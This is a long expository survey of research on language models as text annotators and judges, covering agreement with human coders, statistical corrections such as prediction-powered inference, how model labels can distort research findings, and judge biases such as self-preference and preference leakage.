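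They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the people's average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A separate group of 165 crowd workers agreed with the authors much less than the models did.

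People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, when two of the authors agreed on a text, the models matched the third author 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. For a task about whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added better definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

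Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human coder shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. Their results support this, but a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still produce bad labels. On emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed no more than chance would predict, so matching them would be worthless. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have made the test harder for the models.

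Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, chose a task where even trained people struggle. Twenty-four linguistics students read transcripts of TED talks and decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation. If it did, they labelled it as emotion, judgment of someone's behaviour, or appreciation of a thing. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation and another labelled it as judgment. The table gives the average alpha. The last three rows use a senior linguist's labels as the standard.

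| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Emotion | Judgment | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B with the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large with the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three finer categories, the models agreed with the linguist more than the students agreed with her or with each other. But all these agreement figures are low, and Imamovic and colleagues consider neither the students' nor the models' labels reliable enough to train a classifier. The students were not native English speakers, and the guidelines didn't say whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied.

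Results for hate speech in Bangla were also weak. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 online comments with six possible labels, including "offensive", "harmful" and "violence". Three graduate students had chosen the reference labels by majority vote. Even large models often had F1 scores below 45%, and none met the researchers' criteria for a human-like annotator.

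The researchers also told the models to answer as an annotator with a certain identity. GPT-3.5 changed its label for 31% of comments depending on whether the prompt described the annotator as a journalist. For Qwen 2.5 7B, switching between "female" and "not female" changed fewer than 1%. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so current ones may do better. Part of the problem was that the labels overlapped. A call to beat a man with shoes, for example, is violent, harmful and offensive. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed overlapping labels, especially "offensive".

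### Do human labels deserve to be the standard?

One argument for human labels is that some questions are about people. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) holds that relevance ultimately rests on a human user's judgment, which is subjective and can change over time. It adds that a company can alter its model at any time without telling anyone. Human labels also provide an independent check, because comparing models with each other won't reveal a misconception they all learned from the web.

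The counterargument is that the people who supply the labels are usually not the people whose judgment matters. Crowd workers and GPT-4 are both guessing when they label someone else's search, and at Bing the crowd workers guessed less accurately. Thomas and colleagues also cite a study in which assessors who saw a document again gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether anyone can check the answer. The searcher can say which page was better, and a lawyer can look up what a contract requires. In such cases a wrong label is an error whether a person or a model made it, and labels should be judged by the best available check. Models have not always done well by that standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those agreed by experts in finance, law and biomedicine.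 Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, averaged 64% to 69% with a plain prompt. The best score among them was 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all four averages, and two newer reasoning models were rarely better by a statistically significant margin.

There is no reference answer for whether a joke is offensive. Clearer rules may remove some of the disagreement between annotators, as they did for Nakamura and colleagues, but two careful readers can still differ. Choosing a single "correct" label then means choosing whose opinion counts without saying so. It is more honest to report who the annotators were and keep all their answers, for example by recording that six out of ten found the joke offensive. A model's label can't replace those answers unless someone has checked that it predicts them for the group in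 question.

### Labels drawn from memory

A label can also be factually true but wrong for the dataset. Suppose the task is to label the occupation that a text states or implies, and the text reads "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The right label is "cannot determine", but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose "entertainment" because it recognised the singer's name.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and inserted either the name of one of 995 public figures or an invented name. When the text didn't mention the person's occupation, age or country, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the public figure's occupation in 17.0% of cases, their age bracket in 14.9% and their country in 6.8%. It never did this for the invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered "cannot determine" every time. When the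 text contradicted the public figure's details, for instance by describing a namesake as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models used those details.

Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without evidence, 354 were true of the celebrity. Checking them against an encyclopedia would therefore find few errors, and a human checker who knew the name might make the same mistake. But the dataset would contain extra information only about famous people, which could distort comparisons between them and everyone else.

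Pressure to be accurate made the results worse. When the prompt warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place, the rate for occupation rose from 17.0% to 25.7%. With a promised bonus for every specific answer, it reached 29.3%.

Two changes each brought the rate down to zero. One was to add a sentence saying that the person might only share a name with a celebrity. However, with this sentence GPT-5.6 Luna labeled a person's gender less often when the pronouns made it clear, and its accuracy on gender fell from 86% to 78%. The other was to replace every name with a placeholder, which raised accuracy on gender to 100%. This requires software that reliably finds the names, and it won't work when the name is part of the evidence.

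## How annotation errors change research findings

Researchers usually have a language model label thousands of texts to answer a question, such as whether one party's speeches are ruder than another's. The answer can be wrong even when nearly all the labels are right. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. The title alludes to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, but the study also covers honest mistakes.

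### The same hypotheses with human and model labels

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets of texts that people had already labelled, including tweets, news articles and party manifestos. Eighteen models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, labelled the texts again with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels, whose result they treated as correct, and again with the labels from every model and prompt. They called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the groups did not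 differ.

A false positive is a difference that is significant only with the model's labels. A missed effect is significant only with the human labels, and a reversed effect is significant with both but in opposite directions. The table gives the rate of each error for some of the models. The overall figure averages the false-positive rate with the combined rate of missed and reversed effects.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall |
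|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

Even the best models led to wrong conclusions roughly 30% of the time. When GPT-4o's labels revealed a real effect, the estimated size of that effect was off by 41% on average. Larger models found more of the real effects but were hardly better at avoiding false ones. All 18 models had false-positive rates between 26% and 33%, far above the 8% for random labels. Part of that difference comes from real but weak effects that fall just short of significance with human labels and disappear with random labels. The rest suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

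Borderline results were the least reliable. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the models' labels gave a false positive in nearly 70% of cases. Dallas Card points out in *Language Model Hacking*, a reply to the study, that this has more to do with the threshold than with language models, since p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 represent practically the same evidence. Baumann and colleagues found that the estimates from human and model labels differed by more than chance in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the others, the model may only have moved a borderline result across the threshold. But error rates were also substantial far from the threshold.

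### A gap made of errors

A model can create a false difference by making more mistakes in one group than in the other. Imagine two parties that each insult their opponents in 20% of their speeches. A model catches 90% of the insulting speeches from both parties, but it also flags 5% of party A's harmless speeches and 15% of party B's, perhaps because B's speakers use more slang. The measured rates are:

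Party A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

Party B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30%

If there are equal numbers of speeches from each party, the model has labelled 90% of them correctly, yet its labels show an eight-point gap between the parties that doesn't exist. With 1,000 speeches per party, the p-value for this gap would be below 0.0001, and adding more speeches would make the false result look more certain.

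If the model flagged 10% of the harmless speeches from each party, the measured rate would be 26% for both, with no gap between them. But errors that affect both parties equally can still shrink real differences. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the measured rates would be 26% and 34%, and a small study might miss the difference.

A researcher who corrects for a model's errors using only its average error rates can make a false difference between groups larger. On average, the model in the first example catches 90% of insulting speeches and flags 10% of harmless ones, so the researcher would estimate the true rate from a measured rate *m* as (*m* − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10). That gives 15% for party A and 25% for party B, and the false gap grows from eight points to ten.

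*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a similar failure with real online conversations. Labels from LLMs made conversations appear to escalate when people addressed each other as "you". Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for measured error rates did not fix it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore advises researchers to check a model's errors separately for each class and how those errors distort the final result, instead of relying on average accuracy.

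In the study by Baumann and colleagues, more accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions. On one task, however, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93%, weighted by class size, but an overall error rate of 50% in the conclusions drawn from their labels.

### How far to trust the error rates

About half of the hypotheses used information that came with the datasets, such as the author's sex. Baumann and colleagues created the rest, for example by comparing texts that contain a certain word with texts that don't. Card objects that the word may also influence the model's label. If "Trump" both puts a tweet in a group and makes the model more likely to label it as hostile, the model's errors will almost inevitably differ between the groups. Real studies do make such comparisons, but the average error rate may overstate the rate for studies that don't.

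Card also notes that hardly any two social groups are exactly alike, so some "false positives" may be real differences that the human-labelled dataset was too small to detect. The study included random splits of the texts, where no real difference can exist, but made little use of them.

The human labels are another source of doubt. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts had cleaner labels but were also easier to label. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, criticise an earlier study for comparing several models with a single pool of crowd workers, since a different pool might also have given different results. The same objection applies here, because a second team of human coders might also have overturned some conclusions.

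GPT-4o and the other models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026, so error rates may have fallen. But using three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of model could still turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

### Choosing a model for its answer

Even an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt runs the risks described so far, but a dishonest one can try many combinations and report whichever gives the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false positive. They could also hide 98% of the real effects and reverse 68%. Using only the seven best models, they could still produce false positives for 70% of the hypotheses with no significant difference and hide 68% of the real effects.

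These figures show that the same texts can support opposite conclusions, whether or not the human labels are right. The figures do depend on the number of attempts, and eighteen models with at least five prompts each give about 90 chances to find the desired result. But all the labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o and its smaller version, for every task and prompt, cost only about $520. A reader who reruns the published prompt may well get the published result, and can't tell how many other prompts the researcher tried.

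The standard defence against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. This helps little when the texts and the model already exist, because a researcher can try different prompts and settings first, then register the ones that give the preferred result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the prompt and settings, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

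The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. The first was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI, where the true share is zero. The second was to estimate, from the food diaries of people who had received no treatment, how often the second of two days was lower in calories, where the true answer is half the time. When a combination of prompt and settings gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not give one on the next model released, xAI's Grok 4.20.

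A result counted as false once it was three percentage points from the truth, which is a low threshold. With 100 pairs of diary days, a difference that small can easily arise by chance. About a quarter of the false results recurred with the next model, and waiting for a new model can't remove a bias that both models share.

### Correcting with a small human sample

Accidental errors need a different remedy. Researchers can have people label a random sample of the texts and use it to measure how far the model is off. The best-known version comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a percentage or other average, the estimator is

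corrected estimate = mean of the LLM labels on all texts + mean of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

If a model finds insults in 30% of 10,000 speeches, and on a random 500 of them it finds insults in 28% while people find them in 22%, the corrected estimate is

30% + (22% − 28%) = 24%

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

The method assumes nothing about the model, which can be biased to any degree. But the 500 speeches have to be a random sample, because otherwise the model's average error on them may not be a fair estimate of its average error on all 10,000. If people label the first 500 speeches in the file and those all come from one party, the correction may be badly wrong for the other party's speeches.

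Texts can have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. Each selected text is weighted by the inverse of its chance, so a speech with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten speeches. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), a related method, uses these weights and also learns to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information about the text. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the model's judgments to help choose which texts people check, while keeping the statistical guarantee.

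### Why 500 labels only go so far

The corrected estimate is uncertain mainly because the human sample is small. Its 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the human − LLM differences ÷ 500 + variance of the LLM labels ÷ 10,000)

Suppose the model and the people disagree on 40 of the 500 speeches. In 35 of them, only the model labels the speech as containing an insult, and in the other five, only the people do. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, for yes-or-no labels, the first variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference. Here that is 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.0764. The second variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

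| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the LLM | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| 500 from people | 22% | ± 3.6 points |
| Both, with correction | 24% | ± 2.6 points |

The LLM labels give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 human labels. Even if the model labeled a million speeches, the corrected estimate's interval would only narrow to ± 2.4 points. If the model and the human annotators disagreed on 130 of the 500 speeches, but their averages stayed the same, the interval would be ± 4.5 points, and it would be better to use the human labels alone.

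*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version of the estimator that reduces this risk by multiplying the LLM labels by a weight. The weight falls towards zero if the LLM labels are uninformative, which leaves only the human labels. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the LLM and human labels. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the human labels, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only about 9%.

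Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that even the tuned version can do worse than human labels alone in a small sample. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between model and human labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. With 100 human labels, the threshold is about 0.1, which a useful annotator should easily exceed.

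Comparing groups takes more human labels, because each group needs its own correction. Suppose the two parties in the earlier example each gave 5,000 speeches, and people labelled 250 from each. On average, the correction would remove the false gap of eight points, but the interval around the corrected gap would be about ± 5.7 points, compared with ± 7.0 using the human labels alone. If there were a real gap of five points, the corrected analysis would fail to detect it more often than not.

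### How the corrections performed

Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Without correction, analyses that used LLM labels, alone or mixed with human ones, had false-positive rates of 30% to 38%. They tested two corrections, DSL and confidence-driven inference. The second has people check more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, then adjusts for the uneven selection. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference cut the false-positive rate to about 5%, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real effects much more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than analyses that used the uncorrected mix of LLM and human labels.

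More surprisingly, discarding the LLM labels often gave better results. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used LLM labels. Card finds this puzzling, because in theory using human labels to correct LLM labels should generally work better than using the human labels alone, and wonders whether a few unusual cases distort the average. The same reply cites a parallel study by Yang and colleagues, which found that DSL became useful in most cases only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels.

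Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, got a more favourable result. They used four datasets and labels from four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared each method's estimates with those from a complete set of expert labels. On average, both prediction-powered inference and DSL came closer to the complete-set estimates than the expert sample alone did. DSL performed better overall, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert sample alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

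Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the correct value, while Baumann and colleagues counted verdicts of "significant" or "not significant". Audinet de Pieuchon's team also always used at least 200 expert labels, because the corrections became unstable with fewer. Neither difference explains why human labels alone still did best in the larger study when it used 1,000 of them.

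Better model labels can make the correction more precise. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera combined several open-weight models into one annotator and recovered much of the precision lost through correction.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the sample share a bias, the corrected estimate will have that bias too.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) use an expert's labels to correct ordinary human labels, then use the corrected labels to correct a model's. In their simulations, a model labels 50,000 items, two people label a random tenth of them, and an expert labels between a tenth and a quarter of that tenth. The expert can concentrate on items where the two people disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because both may be wrong. When the ordinary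 human labels were informative, this method had 10% to 17% less error than using the expert's labels alone.

Some texts have no single right label, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The researcher counts every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 20% of speeches are clearly insulting and another 10% are ambiguous, the rate of insulting speeches lies between 20% and 30%. Disagreement among several models helps identify the ambiguous texts, and people review a random sample to correct the estimate of their number. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

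Other methods need no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect measurements of the same thing. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) study cases where the model's labels measure the suspected cause rather than the outcome, such as when researchers ask whether gendered speech in the German parliament affects what happens to legislation. They create measures from separate parts of the data and use one to correct for the errors in another. This kind of correction may not remove errors that the measures share, which is a serious limitation for language models because different models often make the same mistakes.

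## Language models as judges of text and as sources of training preferences

LLM judges mostly score or compare answers to questions that have no answer key, and developers use the results to rank and train models.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how closely language models' verdicts match people's. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets of human judgments on more than 70,000 items. Eleven models judged the same items, mostly with the instructions given to the human judges.

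The researchers measured agreement on labels by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. For graded scores, they used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results. The last column shows how well a single person matched the combined human judgment, where the researchers could estimate it.

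| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with deliberately misleading answers | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is true to its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of English–German translations (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
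| Quality of replies in topical conversations | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o judged recipes as well as a person did, but it did worse than chance at judging safety. Bavaresco and colleagues partly attributed the poor safety results to the models' guardrails, which often led them to refuse or explain instead of answering. But the researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones, which would give a kappa near zero, so refusals can't explain a negative score. Misleading answers hurt weaker judges most. The kappa of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

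On graded tasks, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. They call this speculative, and some of the gap may come from experts and non-experts judging different datasets. All the models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is mostly what judges read when they help train other models.

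### Could the model replace one of the people?

A kappa of 0.5 doesn't tell a developer whether a judge is good enough, because on some tasks people do no better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual people. Suppose three experts and a model each mark the same 100 replies to complaints as helpful or unhelpful. The test works as follows:

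1. Leave out one expert, Ana. For each reply, find the share of the other two experts who agree with the model and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often she does at least as well as the model. If the model is closer to the others on 15 replies, Ana on 20, and they tie on 65, the model's score is 80% and Ana's is 85%.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's score, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. Ana's score falls to 65%.
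4. Test whether the model's score is significantly higher than Ana's reduced score. Here the p-value is below 0.01, so the model beats Ana.
5. Repeat this for the other experts, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Ana lost to the model even though she matched her colleagues slightly better than it did. With an allowance of 10 points she would not have lost, since the p-value would have been about 0.2. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given what it costs, and the researcher decides how large an allowance that justifies.

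Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. These choices are much like those used to train chatbots. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders.

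### When the people disagree

If the experts contradict each other, outperforming one of them proves little. Disagreement usually makes the test harder to pass because it adds noise to every comparison. But Calderon and colleagues warn that a model can also pass because the annotators it is compared with were careless.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study at Apple, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) replaced each round of human scores in turn with a model's scores and measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha. One of their datasets has 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four models, agreed with human scores significantly more than human scores agreed with each other in eight of these combinations, and significantly less in 20.

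Those eight wins are hard to interpret because human agreement in nearly all the combinations was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. On a separate set of web pages translated from English into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human scores agreed at about chance level or worse. Gemini agreed with one round much more than with the other, which suggests a problem in one of the rounds but doesn't show that Gemini is a good judge of Hindi.

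High agreement among human raters can expose a failure by model judges that an average would hide. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions said to score a translation in the wrong variety zero. Human raters did so and agreed closely, with an alpha above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right.

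*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the alternative annotator test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares the mixed panel's agreement, measured by alpha, with the human panel's. Disagreement is 1 minus alpha, and it may rise by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise by 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. The model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of the samples. Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend testing a model only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

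In simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human agreement (alpha) was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when agreement was lower. This matters for training data because people often disagree about which of two outputs they prefer. In four of the study's datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips, human alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with up to 11 models per dataset. With step-by-step prompts, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, the pass rate rose to 47%, although trying several prompts also gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the human annotators was 0.90, and replacing one of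 them with even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

### From a verdict to a training example

Suppose the travel site's chatbot drafts two replies to a guest who found the pool closed. One apologises at length, and the other offers a refund in two sentences. A judge reads both and picks the apology. The site stores the complaint, the chosen reply and the rejected reply as a preference pair. After collecting 10,000 such pairs, it updates the chatbot to make the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

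A common method for this update is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, it computes

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the chosen reply) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)])

Here σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, "old" refers to the chatbot before the update, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its old behaviour. At the start, the chatbot is the same as the old one, so the term in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the apology and halves the probability of the refund, the term in brackets becomes ln 2 − ln ½ = 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

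The formula includes the judge's choice but not the reason for it. If the judge picks the wrong reply at random in a tenth of the pairs, many of these errors cancel out, but a consistent preference for long apologies pushes the chatbot in the same direction with every pair.

Anthropic popularized training on a model's preferences in December 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model compared answers according to written principles. Anthropic used the model's choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and the chatbot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and it replaces some of the human choices in the older reinforcement learning from human feedback.

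Language models now make many of the judgments used to train reward models, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe them as integral to that training in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Their scores can also be used to train other kinds of models. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate generated children's stories from 1 to 5 for how deeply they reflected a given culture. A story about an Arab host scores low if it merely mentions hummus, and high if the guest politely refuses three times while the host insists. The researchers used these scores to train much smaller models that can rank new stories without the judge.

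### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Many studies have found that judges tend to choose their own answers over those of other models. This looks like self-preference, but a strong model's answers may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem with a simple model:

probability that a judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + *b*)

where δ is the difference in quality between the two answers and *b* is the judge's bias towards itself. A fair judge with a better answer (δ = 0.5, *b* = 0) picks itself 62% of the time. So does a biased judge whose answer is no better (δ = 0, *b* = 0.5).

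Chen and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which belongs to the same family as the judges under test. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own output minus the share in which the three models together pick that judge's output.

When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged comparisons between their own answers, Qwen judged itself the winner in 52.3% and Llama judged Qwen the winner in 50.0%. The reference figure was 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its own answers by about two percentage points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the reference, the difference between the two judges would make Qwen seem to favour itself.

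The reference is itself made of language models. In a check on 100 questions, it gave the stronger of two Llama models 66% of the wins, and people gave that model 63%. But the reference and the people agreed on only 74% of the individual questions.

Small models had by far the largest bias scores. Qwen scored 41.7 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are fairer, but a high score can also come from incompetence. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and score 40 points without favouring them.

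Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 other models scores out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. It judged each pair once in each order, because some judges prefer whichever answer comes first. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when the two answers came from other models.

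LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral, and stronger models were not reliably less biased.

Having a judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority, reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. Some of the remaining bias may be a difference in taste. A model that writes in numbered lists because it rates them as clear will also favor them as a judge, even if it doesn't recognize its own answer. The effect on a chatbot trained on its verdicts is the same whether or not it recognizes its own answers.

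*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 ingredients and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

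Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than others' selections. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose ratings varied little, with at least 81% on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average gap was 0.003 points.

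They then labeled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of their true source. All ten judges showed this pattern. Compared with unlabeled ratings, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them.

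Developers can easily remove such labels. The rest of the result may not carry over to ordinary text, because the experiment removed the familiar phrasing and formatting that a judge might favour. Chen and colleagues found that phrasing and formatting do matter. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

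### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model's answers because that model learned from the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that are related to the generator of a model's training data. It distinguishes three relationships: the generator and the judge are the same model, one learned from the other or from its output, or both belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

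In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. They did this with two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using versions not yet trained to follow instructions because these were less likely to already imitate another chatbot. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two standard question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

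The leakage score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The same is true of Gemini and its student, so the leakage score is 20%. The table shows the actual scores, averaged over the two sets of questions.

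| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

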